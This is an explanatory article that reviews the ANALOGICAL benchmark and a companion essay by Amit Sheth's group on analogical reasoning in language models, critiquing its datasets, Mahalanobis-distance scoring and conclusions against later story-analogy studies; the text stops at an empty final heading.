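# Amit Sheth and colleagues on analogies in language models: the ANALOGICAL benchmark and the case for neurosymbolic AI

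## What did Sheth and his colleagues mean by an analogy, and why test language models on it?

An analogy is a likeness between two things or situations based on shared relations, not only shared features. An electron looks nothing like a planet, but it circles a nucleus roughly as a planet circles the sun, so a teacher can use the solar system to explain the atom. Psychologists have long used analogy questions in intelligence tests, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the idea to test their systems.

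In 2023 a group around Amit Sheth, a computer scientist at the University of South Carolina, published two linked works claiming that language models cope with simple analogies but fail as analogies grow more complex. In *ANALOGICAL*, Wijesiriwardene, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark (a fixed collection of test data for comparing models) and ran eight language models on it. They used text length as a measure of complexity. In *Why Do We Need Neurosymbolic AI to Model Pragmatic Analogies?*, a five-page essay, Wijesiriwardene, Sheth and colleagues (2023) argued for neurosymbolic AI as a remedy. In their account, an analogy is more complex when it requires more knowledge from outside the text. This version of the claim is more interesting but also harder to test.

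Thilini Wijesiriwardene, first author of both the benchmark paper and the essay, was then Sheth's doctoral student and defended a dissertation in October 2025. Sheth is eighth of nine authors on the benchmark and second of four on the essay, a position piece with no experiment. It appeared in a department that Sheth edited at the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The other two essayists are Valerie Shalin, a psychologist at Wright State University, and Amitava Das, an AI researcher at South Carolina who also worked on the benchmark. Sheth is now founding director and chief executive of the Indian AI Research Organisation in Gujarat (ANI, 2026, *IIT Gandhinagar Partners with IAIRO to Boost AI Research and Talent*) and a professor at South Carolina (Sharma, 2026, *Indian AI Research Organisation’s Founding Director, Dr Amit Sheth, In Conversation*).

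### Relations, representation and purpose

Wijesiriwardene and colleagues describe analogical reasoning as using a familiar domain, the source, to make inferences about a less familiar one, the target. In their first example, the source is cooking and the target is photosynthesis. The comparison might be that a cook uses heat to turn ingredients into a meal, much as a leaf uses sunlight to turn water and carbon dioxide into sugar. Although the two processes look different, a pupil who knows that food doesn't cook without heat can infer that a leaf doesn't make sugar without light.

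The idea that analogies depend on relations comes from cognitive science, especially the work of the psychologist Dedre Gentner. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed that the rules for interpreting an analogy depend on how pieces of knowledge connect, not on what they are about. As Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, summarise the theory, two situations can be alike in the attributes of their parts, in the relations among those parts, or in both. A close match in both is a "literal similarity", and a match in attributes alone is a "mere appearance" match. An analogy has similar relations but dissimilar attributes. These are matters of degree. Gentner added a preference for what she called systematicity, meaning that a good analogy carries over a connected system of relations, such as a chain of causes, rather than separate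 matches.

Gentner and Forbus (2025) give a short example: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." The listener lines up the two chases, then matches the animals by their roles. Fido corresponds to Fluffy because both are chasers, and Fluffy corresponds to Squeaky because both are chased. Fluffy in the first sentence can't also correspond to Fluffy in the second, although they are identical, because each element can have only one match. The listener can then use these matches to make inferences. Someone who hears that Fluffy hid because Fido was in pursuit will guess that Squeaky hid too, though the guess may be wrong.

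Structure mapping starts from situations that someone has already divided into objects and relations. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell thought the main difficulty came earlier, in how a solver comes to see a situation in those terms. In *Why Do We Need Neuro-Symbolic AI to Model Pragmatic Analogies?*, a longer version of the essay, Wijesiriwardene, Sheth and colleagues (2023) describe this as treating analogy as a problem of perception under constraints. In Hofstadter's letter puzzles, for example, a solver might be told that *abc* becomes *abd* and asked what *lmn* becomes. Most people would say *lmo*, but as Petersen and colleagues point out, *lmd* also follows a valid rule. The choice depends on whether the solver has represented the change as "move the last letter on by one" or as "turn the last letter into d", and careful matching afterwards can't settle which rule to use.

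Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard added purpose as one of three pressures on the mapping between source and target. The mapping should pair elements one to one, favour elements with similar meanings, and serve the goal for which someone is drawing the analogy. None of these pressures is an absolute rule. In a lesson on orbits, for example, a teacher leaves out the number of planets because it is irrelevant. Holyoak and Thagard called the third pressure "pragmatic centrality", and the essay's "pragmatic" analogies also emphasise purpose.

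People also find analogies hard. Petersen and colleagues report that people generally solve near analogies, whose two sides come from similar domains, more easily than far ones. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, adds that people often fail to recall a relevant earlier case that they demonstrably remember, and tend to recall cases that share surface features with the new one, though other researchers later disputed these findings. So a drop in a model's performance as surface similarity decreases would not by itself distinguish the model from a person.

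### From word vectors to sentences

Language models entered this story through their embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, by which a model represents a word or a text. The model's training sets these numbers from the contexts in which words occur, so that words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a method for producing such vectors, and showed that simple arithmetic on them could answer analogy questions. For "a is to b as c is to what?", one computes

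d′ = c − a + b

and picks the word in the vocabulary whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as d′. For "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?", one takes the vector for Rome, subtracts Paris, adds France, and should land near Italy.

This test was attractive because nobody had trained the vectors to solve analogies, so success suggested that the step from a capital to its country was roughly the same throughout the space. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues note in the benchmark paper that word analogies played a central part in judging word2vec and its rivals GloVe and fastText between 2013 and 2017.

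Petersen and colleagues list several flaws in the test. The arithmetic works less well the farther apart the words in the question lie. Mikolov's group also barred the three question words as answers. Without that rule, the nearest word is often one of them, so the answer to the question about Rome might be "Rome" or "France". Many of the standard questions concern only word endings. Anyone who knows that *try* gives *trying* can turn the made-up verb *zoop* into *zooping* without knowing what *zoop* means.

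Word analogies are an intrinsic test because they examine the vectors themselves. An extrinsic test gives a model a task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and measures how often it answers correctly. GLUE (2018) and its harder successor SuperGLUE (2019) are collections of such tasks, and they became the usual way to evaluate the models that followed word2vec. A good GLUE score is useful, but it doesn't show what the model has represented, since a model can exploit accidental regularities in a task's data. A neat arrangement of vectors doesn't guarantee good performance on any task either.

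Many of those newer models were encoder models. An encoder model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, turns a whole passage into embeddings that depend on context, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". It is trained mainly to fill in masked words, and it is not built to hold a conversation or write answers. In the benchmark paper, "large language models" refers to BERT and models of roughly that generation, which a reader in 2026 could easily miss.

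Wijesiriwardene and colleagues wanted an intrinsic test for these models that went beyond words to sentences and paragraphs. They hypothesized that a good model should place analogous texts close together. For example, they write that "I can speak two languages" and "I am bilingual" should be close together, while "I like chocolate" and "I do not like chocolate" should not.

The bilingual pair is a paraphrase, though. Both sentences attribute the same ability to the same person, which makes them a literal similarity in Gentner's scheme, and neither is a source that helps explain the other. The benchmark therefore uses "analogy" much more broadly than cognitive science does, or than the essay does in its own account of source and target.

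Wijesiriwardene and colleagues also define analogy there as symmetric: if X is analogous to Y, then Y is analogous to X. An experiment described by Gentner and Forbus gives this definition some support. It used strongly directional metaphors, such as "Some salesmen are bulldozers". People who had to respond within half a second found the reversed versions as comprehensible as the originals, but when given 1.6 seconds, people strongly preferred the originals. Gentner and Forbus conclude that people first align the two sides symmetrically and only then project inferences from one to the other. The distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it could at best reflect the first step.

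### Four kinds of analogy

The benchmark has six levels of analogy. For the essay, Wijesiriwardene and colleagues reworked them into four, in order of how much outside knowledge each is supposed to require. (Petersen and colleagues, who cite this work, sort analogies by the format of the data instead, which spares them from deciding in advance what a solver needs to know.)

Lexical analogies, also called proportional analogies, are the kind with four terms. In "Paris : France :: Rome : ?" the relation has a name, *capital_of*, and a solver can retrieve it from the first pair and apply it to the second. In "caricature : drawing :: limerick : ?" the solver has no stored label to retrieve and must construct a relation. In the longer version, Wijesiriwardene and colleagues loosely suggest "witty_creation". They expect models to manage the first example, because training data probably contains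 such explicit relations, and to struggle where a relation is rare or unusual. The distinction is fair, but the example is weak. A caricature is a type of drawing and a limerick is a type of poem, so a solver that knows only *type_of*, which the essay counts among the easy relations, still arrives at "poem".

Syntactic analogies hold between sentences with similar grammar, such as "A cat meowed at me" and "A dog barked at my brother". Solving them requires knowing how words combine and depend on one another. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues think language models are well suited to this and scale better than hand-written grammar rules. But their two example sentences also share most of their meaning, since in each a household animal makes its usual noise at a person. Pairing the dog sentence with "A boat sailed to my village", which has much the same grammar but a different meaning, would be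 a stricter test of whether a model had recognized the structure.

The essay illustrates semantic analogies with a metaphor, "She has a heart of gold." The literal meanings of heart and gold are far apart, and in the authors' view the metaphor blends the two domains, whereas other analogies map one onto the other. To interpret the phrase, a reader has to know what people value about gold and what they associate with the heart, which grammar and word statistics supposedly do not supply. The evidence for this is thin. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues cite a survey reporting that language models cannot tell meaningful assertions from nonsense, and infer that they probably cannot interpret metaphor either. "Heart of gold" is also a stock idiom found in dictionaries, so a model could learn it as a fixed phrase, and the example of salesmen and bulldozers would have made the point better.

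The essay focuses on pragmatic analogies, which run over several sentences, often a paragraph, and describe both source and target. They contain many concepts in varied relations, along with abstractions that no single word in the text expresses, and they serve a purpose, often teaching. The essay's example compares the Trojan horse with an attack by malicious software. The citizens of Troy let in the wooden horse, just as an employee accepts harmless-looking software. A student learns the lesson by seeing both episodes as naive behaviour, since pairing the citizens with the employee teaches very little. The essay argues that a solver must know how each domain works to recognise the naivety in both.

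Wijesiriwardene and colleagues give several reasons why a language model alone should fail at this. They argue that general training data is unlikely to contain the vocabulary of two distant domains side by side, and that models capture word order imperfectly, although it determines who did what to whom. The structure to be mapped is also scattered over a long passage, and capturing it takes very large models and extended training, which they call impractical. This last reason weakens as computing gets cheaper.

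They propose supplying the knowledge separately, in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity, such as Paris, *capital_of*, France. Large general graphs already exist, such as DBpedia and ConceptNet, as do specialised ones for subjects as narrow as Greek mythology. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit symbolic knowledge, such as these graphs, or with rules. In the version the essay sketches, knowledge graphs help turn each side of the analogy into an "analogy concept graph" before any matching begins.

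Some of the knowledge needed to understand an analogy lies outside the passage that states it, and Wijesiriwardene and colleagues observe that all the cognitive scientists they draw on accept this. But the model may have learned that knowledge in training, with Greek myth coming from some documents and computer security from others. The case for adding a knowledge graph depends on the stronger claim that the model lacks this knowledge or has it in a form it cannot use for matching relations. The Trojan horse is a poor illustration of that claim. Security writers named a class of malicious software after it and have retold the story ever since, so ordinary training data probably covers this analogy better than most other distant ones.

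Gentner and Forbus were more cautious than the essay, even though they have spent four decades working on a symbolic program that performs structure mapping. They wrote in 2025 that it is still an open question whether generative AI can carry out analogical processing without a symbolic system attached.

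## How does the ANALOGICAL benchmark work, and what did it find?

ANALOGICAL consists of about 717,000 pairs of texts in thirteen datasets, which Wijesiriwardene and colleagues arranged in six levels. It measures the distance between a model's vectors for the two texts in each pair. In twelve of the datasets, the paired texts count as analogous, so a model succeeds by placing them close together. The thirteenth pairs sentences with their negations, which the model should place far apart.

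The levels run from single words to paragraphs. The authors measure complexity by text length, but length can't explain the whole order, because levels three, four and five all compare one sentence with another.

### The six levels

Level one covers words, and two of its four datasets pair one word with another. One is the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) compiled in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. It covers 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, such as *cat* and *feline* or *student* and *students*. Where BATS lists several acceptable answers, Wijesiriwardene and colleagues made each a separate pair, such as *afraid* and *terrified* or *afraid* and *horrified*, which gave them 2,880 pairs. The other, MSR, has 44,584 pairs from a Microsoft Research collection that Gao, Bian and Liu (2014), in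 *WordRep*, drew from Wikipedia, dictionaries and WordNet, a lexical database of English.

In both of these collections, a question originally consisted of two pairs, such as *succeed* is to *fail* as *major* is to *minor*. ANALOGICAL treats a single pair as an analogy, so a model should place *succeed* and *fail* close together. On level four, however, it should keep a sentence and its opposite apart.

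The other two datasets on level one do have four terms, as in *calculator : compute :: clamp : grip*. The Google dataset contains the 19,544 questions that Mikolov's group wrote for word2vec. They are built from only 573 word pairs, by Gao and colleagues' count, and more than half of the questions about meaning concern capital cities, so the set has limited variety. The SAT dataset contains 1,106 problems that Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues collected for *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021). Of these, 374 come mainly from the SAT, the American college admission test, and the rest from a website for English learners. In one of the original problems, a student has to see that *word : language* matches *note : music* better than it matches *week : year*, even though weeks make up a year much as words make up a language. ANALOGICAL leaves out the wrong options and uses only the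 distance between the two matching pairs.

Level two pairs a word with a phrase or sentence. The Crossword dataset has 100,000 answers with their clues, such as *amen* and "famous last word". The WordNet dataset has 104,356 words with their definitions, such as *abstraction* and "a general concept formed by extracting common features from specific examples".

Level three, the syntactic level, pairs a sentence with a damaged copy of itself. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues took sentences from SNLI, a Stanford collection for studying whether one sentence follows from another. They deleted 20% of the words, replaced 20% with a blank marker, or shuffled 20%, which gave three datasets of 100,000 pairs each. For example, deletion turns "A person on a horse jumps over a broken-down airplane" into "a person on a horse broken-down airplane". They concede that these datasets are crude and suggest swapping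 nouns and verbs for words of similar meaning in a later version.

Level four covers negation. Stanford NLP's *Stanford Contradiction Corpora* include a set of sentence pairs to which the researchers added negative markers such as "no" or "not". Wijesiriwardene and colleagues paired each negated sentence with a copy that lacks the marker, for example "Interior ministry worker was killed by a mercenary group" with the same sentence beginning "No interior ministry worker". The published paper lists 899 such pairs, while the preprint lists 100,000. The smaller number is much more plausible, since the development part of the Stanford set has 102 pairs.

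Level five has 100,000 pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, meaning that if the first is true, the second should be too. The paper's example pairs "All this is their information again" with "This information belongs to them". Entailment often works in only one direction. A man playing a guitar is playing an instrument, but a man playing an instrument may be playing the flute. Entailment therefore fits poorly with the paper's definition of analogy as symmetric.

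Level six, labeled metaphor, pairs a sentence with a paragraph. In the ePiC dataset, a proverb such as "Keep your powder dry" goes with a story about a woman who carries pepper spray and a whistle whenever she goes running. To build the dataset, Ghosh and Srivastava (2021) paid crowd workers to write ten stories for each of 250 proverbs and told them to avoid the proverb's own words, so a proverb shares an average of 1.27 words with its own story, compared with 1.06 with a random one. These pairs are the closest the benchmark comes to analogy in Gentner's sense. The stories make 2,500 pairs, but Wijesiriwardene and colleagues list 42,501 without explaining the difference. The level's second dataset, Quotes, has 998 quotations with explanations of their meaning.

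Some researchers would not call the sentence datasets analogies. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-based hierarchical attention models for solving analogy puzzles*, reserve the term for sets of four sentences in which the middle two are interchangeable. For example, "I talk to her" is to "He talked to her" as "I go to the park" is to "He went to the park". By that standard, they note, ANALOGICAL is a set of sentence pairs.

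### From a pair of texts to a score

Wijesiriwardene and colleagues tested eight models from 2018 to 2022: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, LinkBERT, SpanBERT, XLNet, T5 and ELECTRA. Most are variations on BERT. RoBERTa, for instance, trained on ten times as much text, and SpanBERT trained by filling in runs of adjacent words instead of isolated ones. T5 differs more because it can also write text, but the researchers used only its vectors. They used the base-sized version of each model without further training.

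The authors first turned each text into one vector, using the classification token, a marker that BERT-style models add to every input and whose vector can represent the whole text. They chose it because it was the simplest option, and acknowledge that they set aside existing research on better ways to represent sentences. T5 has no such token, and they don't say what they used instead. They also don't explain how they turned a word pair such as *calculator : compute* into a single vector.

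The second step is to measure the distance between the two vectors, which they did in three ways. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between vectors u and v:

CD(u, v) = 1 − Σuᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them:

ED(u, v) = √Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)²

Mahalanobis distance also corrects for the way the dimensions vary together:

MD(u, v) = √((u − v)ᵀ C⁻¹ (u − v))

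Here C is the dataset's covariance matrix, a table of how much each dimension varies and how strongly any two dimensions rise and fall together, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.

To illustrate the correction, suppose vectors have two dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. One pair of vectors differs by +1 on both dimensions, and another differs by +1 on the first and −1 on the second. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 for both pairs. The Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 for the first pair but 4.47 for the second, because dimensions that normally rise together rarely move in opposite directions.

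Sheth and colleagues prefer Mahalanobis distance because, they argue, the dimensions of word vectors are highly correlated, and the other two measures do not account for this. To support this, they represented words by 41 broad categories of meaning from WordNet and found very high correlations between some categories, such as 0.98 between nouns of quantity and verbs of consumption. This evidence is indirect, because the categories are not the 768 dimensions of a typical vector in the experiment. They also did not check any of the three distances against human judgements of similarity.

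In the third step, they averaged the distances over all pairs in a dataset. They concede that this hides any difference between easy and hard pairs. Finally, they rescaled each model's thirteen averages to run from 0 to 1:

score = (average − smallest average) / (largest average − smallest average)

The published PDF carries the unscaled averages as text inside one of its charts, so a reader can follow the calculation. T5's smallest Mahalanobis average is 15.08, on negation, and its largest is 42.86, on SAT. Its average on BATS is 16.12, which gives

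(16.12 − 15.08) / (42.86 − 15.08) = 1.04 / 27.78 ≈ 0.04

A score is therefore a position within one model's own range, not a percentage of correct answers. SpanBERT's average on BATS is 16.49, slightly larger than T5's, but its score there is 0.00 because 16.49 is its smallest average on any dataset.

### The results

Testing eight models on thirteen datasets with three distance measures gives 312 results. The table shows the Mahalanobis scores, which Wijesiriwardene and colleagues base their conclusions on. Lower scores are better, except on negation.

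| Level | Dataset | Pairs | Range over eight models | SpanBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Word | BATS | 2,880 | 0.00–0.81 | 0.00 |
| | MSR | 44,584 | 0.25–0.82 | 0.25 |
| | Google | 19,544 | 0.74–1.00 | 1.00 |
| | SAT | 1,106 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2. Word and sentence | Crossword | 100,000 | 0.54–1.00 | 0.54 |
| | WordNet | 104,356 | 0.58–0.99 | 0.58 |
| 3. Syntactic | Reordering | 100,000 | 0.42–0.90 | 0.42 |
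| | Deletion | 100,000 | 0.00–0.62 | 0.23 |
| | Masking | 100,000 | 0.38–0.94 | 0.39 |
| 4. Negation | Negation | 899 | 0.00–0.60 | 0.23 |
| 5. Entailment | Entailment | 100,000 | 0.45–0.88 | 0.49 |
| 6. Metaphor | ePiC | 42,501 | 0.31–1.00 | 0.61 |
| | Quotes | 998 | 0.58–1.00 | 0.59 |

SpanBERT has the lowest score, alone or tied, on six of the twelve datasets where low is good, and the authors treat it as the best model overall. On BATS, RoBERTa scores 0.81, while the other seven models score between 0.00 and 0.04.

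By cosine distance, though, RoBERTa looks like the best model at almost every level. Its unscaled cosine distance is 0.005 or less on ten datasets, even between a proverb and its story. The authors discount this result because cosine distance ignores correlations between dimensions. The appendix can't be used to compare the two measures because its "Cosine Distance" table repeats the Mahalanobis scores exactly. The cosine results appear only in the charts.

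No model scores below 0.74 on Google or SAT. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues attribute this to the implicit relations in these datasets. A model has to infer that the second word in *calculator : compute* is what the first is for before it can match the pair with *clamp : grip*. They suggest that outside knowledge might help, an idea their essay develops.

However, the contrast with BATS is probably due largely to the task. When Gladkova and colleagues used vector arithmetic on both sets, the older embedding method GloVe answered 80.4% of the Google questions correctly but only 28.5% of those in BATS. In ANALOGICAL, the results are better on BATS than on the Google set. Placing *afraid* near *terrified* requires only that words with related meanings have similar vectors, whereas *England : London* and *China : Beijing* share a relation but refer to different places.

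The way models are tested also affects their results on the SAT problems. Ushio and colleagues wrote each option as a sentence, such as "word is to language as note is to music", and had models score how plausible it was. RoBERTa and GPT-2 did best overall, while BERT never beat ordinary word embeddings. In ANALOGICAL, RoBERTa and BERT have nearly the same results on SAT, at 0.95 and 0.97.

Sheth and colleagues attribute the level-two scores of 0.54 and above to abstraction, since one word has to capture the meaning of a whole phrase or sentence. They offer this as a conjecture and note that no established benchmark for abstraction exists. Level three is easier, as they expected, because the alterations are so simple. On that level, every model has its lowest score for deletion, and all but XLNet have their highest for reordering.

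The models show the clearest sign of weakness on negation. T5 and RoBERTa both score 0.00, placing a sentence and its negation about as close together as anything in the benchmark. XLNet does best, at 0.60. The result is starker by Euclidean distance, with seven of the eight models having their smallest average on this dataset. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models handled negation badly. But a sentence and its negation differ by only a word or so, as do a sentence and its damaged copy on level three, so a model whose vectors mostly reflect shared words would do well on level three and badly on level four. XLNet shows the opposite pattern, separating negated sentences best but scoring worst on all three kinds of damaged copy.

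For entailment, Sheth and colleagues single out T5, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, with scores of 0.45 to 0.49, as exceptions to generally poor performance. ELECTRA's score of 0.53 is hardly different. The researchers attribute the poor performance to the difficulty language models have in interpreting meaning.

Sheth and colleagues judge that six of the eight models struggle at the metaphor level, and attribute this to compositionality, the way the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts. The two exceptions are presumably LinkBERT and XLNet, which score 0.31 and 0.32 on ePiC. But the same two models score 0.98 and 1.00 on Quotes, which compositionality doesn't explain. Their unscaled averages are also identical to two decimal places on BATS, Google and ePiC, which is strange for two models with different training, and the paper doesn't explain it.

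Ghosh and Srivastava had already run a test on their proverbs that is easier to interpret, because it includes wrong answers. For each story, they picked the proverb, out of 250, whose vector was most similar to the story's. This gave the right proverb 0.36% of the time with BERT's vectors, slightly below the 0.40% expected from guessing, and 1.64% of the time with RoBERTa's. Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained to produce sentence vectors, reached 13.44%. When they first trained the models on some of the stories, RoBERTa did best, at 28.2%. So the vectors of ordinary encoder models are indeed poor at matching proverbs to stories, although the gap between BERT and Sentence-BERT suggests that much depends on the training.

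Wijesiriwardene and colleagues base their overall conclusion on the best score for each dataset. Apart from deletion, they see these scores generally rise from level to level, and conclude that identifying analogies becomes harder for language models as complexity increases. But the highest, and therefore worst, of these scores are on Google (0.74) and SAT (0.75), which are both level-one datasets.

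## Do the benchmark's results show a limit on what language models can reason about?

If analogies become harder for language models from one level to the next, the scores should rise with the levels, but they do so over only part of the range. SpanBERT, which Wijesiriwardene and colleagues rate as the best model, averages 0.50 on words, 0.56 on words paired with sentences, 0.35 on damaged copies, 0.49 on entailment and 0.60 on metaphor. These figures leave out negation, where a high score is good. SpanBERT's scores rise from level three upward, as do those of five of the other seven models. But all eight models do better on level three than on level two, and SpanBERT's worst individual results are on the level-one word pairs.

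The scores can't show which model is best either, because each model has its own scale, though they can rank datasets for one model. T5 has a smaller unscaled average than SpanBERT on all thirteen datasets. SpanBERT's scores look good partly because it did so badly on the Google questions, where its average of 53.72 stretches its scale and pushes its other scores down. If its Google average had matched its SAT average of 44.43, its Crossword score would have been 0.72 instead of 0.54, with no change in how it represents crosswords. T5's smaller averages don't make it the best model, since it's unclear how the researchers obtained its vectors.

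### What the distances measure

Shared wording explains the pattern better than complexity does. A sentence shares most of its words with a damaged copy of itself and fewer with a sentence that follows from it, while a proverb and its story share about one word. A word and its definition often share none, which would explain why level two is harder than level three.

The negation pairs also share nearly all their words, so they help to test this. All eight models place a sentence closer to its negation than to a sentence that follows from it. SpanBERT's average distance is 25.04 for negations and 34.83 for entailment. Its average for sentences with a fifth of their words deleted is 25.01, almost the same as for negations, although of these two only the deletions are meant to be close.

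The metaphor results are hard to interpret because only the negation dataset contains pairs that a model should place far apart. The average distance of 39 between a proverb and its own story is hard to judge without knowing the distance between that proverb and other stories.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, estimates that distance. Suppose the covariance matrix comes from the same vectors that the researchers compare. The Mahalanobis correction then removes the correlations between the vectors' 768 dimensions and gives each dimension a variance of 1. The difference between two unrelated vectors has a variance of 2 in each dimension, so their expected squared distance is 2 × 768 = 1,536, and they should lie about √1,536 ≈ 39.2 apart. On ePiC, five of the eight models average between 38.9 and 39.1, and on Quotes, seven average between 37.9 and 38.6. Most of the models therefore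 seem to place a proverb about as far from its own story as from an unrelated text. This fits the earlier finding that BERT's vectors match proverbs to stories no better than guessing.

The check is only indicative, because Wijesiriwardene and colleagues don't explain how they estimated the covariance, and several of their word-pair averages exceed 39.2, the largest being 54.5. One possible reason for the high averages is that they joined the two words' vectors end to end. That would double the number of dimensions and raise the expected distance between unrelated pairs from 39.2 to 55.4, close to what BERT, SpanBERT and ELECTRA average on the Google questions. In that case, part of the apparent difficulty of word pairs would come from the longer vectors.

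Even a solid result of this kind would concern one vector per text, compared in one way.

### Vectors and analogies between stories

Later studies added the missing comparison. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) used 18 problems from a 1993 experiment by Gentner and colleagues. In one, a principal raises his own salary but refuses the teachers a rise, and a teacher sets fire to his office in revenge. Two other stories feature a sailor, a captain's holiday and an explosion in the captain's cabin. In the true analogy, the sailor blows up the cabin because the captain has taken a holiday and denied one to the crew. In the false analogy, the sailor blows it up out of impatience, before the captain announces anything.

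BERT's vectors placed the true analogy closer to the source in 14 of the 18 problems (78%). People chose correctly 84.7% of the time. Guessing would get at least 14 right only about 1.5% of the time, so the vectors probably did carry some relevant information. But the differences in similarity were small and didn't correlate with how easy people found each problem. Wording may also have helped BERT, since in the example only the true analogy repeats the source's remark about deciding to take revenge.

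Cheng, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *STORYANALOGY*, separated analogy from general similarity more directly. They used a language model to help produce 24,388 pairs of very short stories, then had crowd workers rate each pair from 0 to 3 on two scales. Entity similarity measures how alike the things and topics in the stories are, and relation similarity measures how alike the connections among them are. Following Gentner's definition of analogy, they computed

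analogy score = relation similarity / (1 + entity similarity)

A stream becoming a river and a child becoming an adult have a relation similarity of 2.8 and an entity similarity of 0.6, which gives an analogy score of 1.75. Two descriptions of a man's broken memory are more alike in both respects, with ratings of 3.0 and 2.7, but their analogy score is only 0.81.

The similarity of RoBERTa's vectors correlated at 0.34 with entity similarity and 0.29 with relation similarity, but only 0.06 with the analogy score. The correlation with the analogy score was 0.01 for a commercial embedding model from OpenAI and 0.625 for people. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such embeddings are suitable for finding literal similarities but not analogies.

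The low correlations are partly due to the formula, because a measure that rises with both kinds of similarity can't closely track a score that rises with one and falls with the other. This is also a problem for ANALOGICAL, which treats closeness as the sign of an analogy. Training RoBERTa on some of the story pairs raised its correlation with the analogy score to 0.25. Cheng and colleagues call ANALOGICAL's setting "fundamentally different" from theirs, because it counts existing sentence relations such as entailment and negation as analogies.

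In a follow-up study, *On the Relationship between Sentence Analogy Identification and Sentence Structure Encoding* (2023), Wijesiriwardene, Wickramarachchi and colleagues in Sheth's group tested whether models that represent sentence structure well are also better at identifying sentence analogies. They took 100,000 sentences from levels three to five and used 80,000 of them to train a probe, a small model designed to recover a sentence's structure from a larger model's vectors. They tested the probe on another 10,000. One version was trained to recover grammatical structure, such as which word is the subject of which verb, and the other to recover the structure of the meaning.

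Across the eight models, analogy identification had a rank correlation of 0.95 with grammar and 0.33 with meaning. The correlation with meaning had a p-value of 0.42, so one that large would often appear among eight models even if the two were unrelated. The abstract nevertheless reports a positive correlation with both.

There are reasons to doubt even the stronger result. About 69% of the sentences came from the damaged-copy datasets. The researchers measured each model's analogy ability by averaging its rescaled distances, which can't rank models against one another. On one of the three components of the meaning scores, T5 got 0.37 and the other seven models all got 0.38, but standardising these nearly identical values put T5 2.65 standard deviations below the mean. If the results hold, they suggest that models score better on ANALOGICAL's sentence levels when they grasp grammar, which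 is far from recognising the same relations in two different situations.

### Models that answer questions

Researchers can ask chat models, unlike BERT, which of several stories is the best analogy, but the early results were poor. Cheng and colleagues gave models a source story and four candidates. For "Carbonic acid in rainwater breaks down rock. Plants grow in rock", the right answer was a story about salt water eroding metal and corals thriving on it. One wrong answer used similar nouns to the source, describing plant roots breaking up rock. GPT-3.5 chose this kind of wrong answer 55.8% of the time. It averaged 37.1% correct, compared with 85.7% for people and 25% for guessing.

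In *ANALOBENCH*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how story length affects models' ability to recognize analogies. They wrote 340 one-sentence stories, such as "A fallen tree cannot provide shade", and sorted them into 47 groups of analogous stories. GPT-4 then expanded each story into two longer versions, one of about ten sentences and one of about thirty. In the main task, a model was given a story and had to pick the analogous one from four options.

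| Accuracy (%) | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 66.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 2 (70 billion parameters) | 71.8 | 51.2 | 31.5 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Larger versions of the same open model did better on single sentences but barely improved on the longer stories. Ye and colleagues infer that language models lack some key mechanism for thinking analogically. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4, which trailed people by 6.9 points on single sentences and 6.0 points on ten sentences. The gap widened to 12.6 points on thirty sentences, but people answered only 30 questions of that length, so their score has a standard error of about eight points.

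Length is also a doubtful measure of complexity, both here and in ANALOGICAL. GPT-4 made the stories longer by adding detail to the same analogies, and the human judges said the thirty-sentence versions were easier than the ten-sentence ones because the extra detail helped them tell the stories apart.

*Zero-shot Comparison of Large Language Models (LLMs) Reasoning Abilities on Long-text Analogies* (Combs, Bihl and colleagues, January 2025) reports tests at the US Air Force Research Laboratory of thirteen models from spring 2024. In one test, models ranked five stories by how analogous they were to a source. GPT-4 did best, putting 70% of the stories in the right position. All of its errors came from swapping the same two stories. One was a true analogy with new characters, and the other had familiar characters and similar events but a different causal structure. GPT-4 ranked the second above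 the true analogy in 12 of the 16 problems, so the 70% figure greatly overstates how well it recognised analogies.

On a second set of stories, where guessing would score 33.3%, GPT-4o did best with 46.4%, and nine of the thirteen models scored below chance. The order of the options may explain some of these failures. Combs and colleagues did not randomise the order, and the right answer was never the first option. Inani and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4 got 89% of story analogies right when the correct answer came first and 61% when it came second. A model biased towards the first option would do badly on this test even if it could otherwise identify the analogies.

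Inani and colleagues avoided the problem by putting the true analogy first in half of their trials. On the same 18 problems they had used with BERT, GPT-4o got 82% right and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got 85%, about the same as people. When the models first wrote themselves hints about the stories, their scores rose to 88.5% and 91.5%. Both candidates had the same characters, so surface similarity favoured neither as strongly as it had in the Air Force tests. It seems these models could follow causal structure but often gave too much weight to familiar characters when the two conflicted.

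### Newer models and new problems

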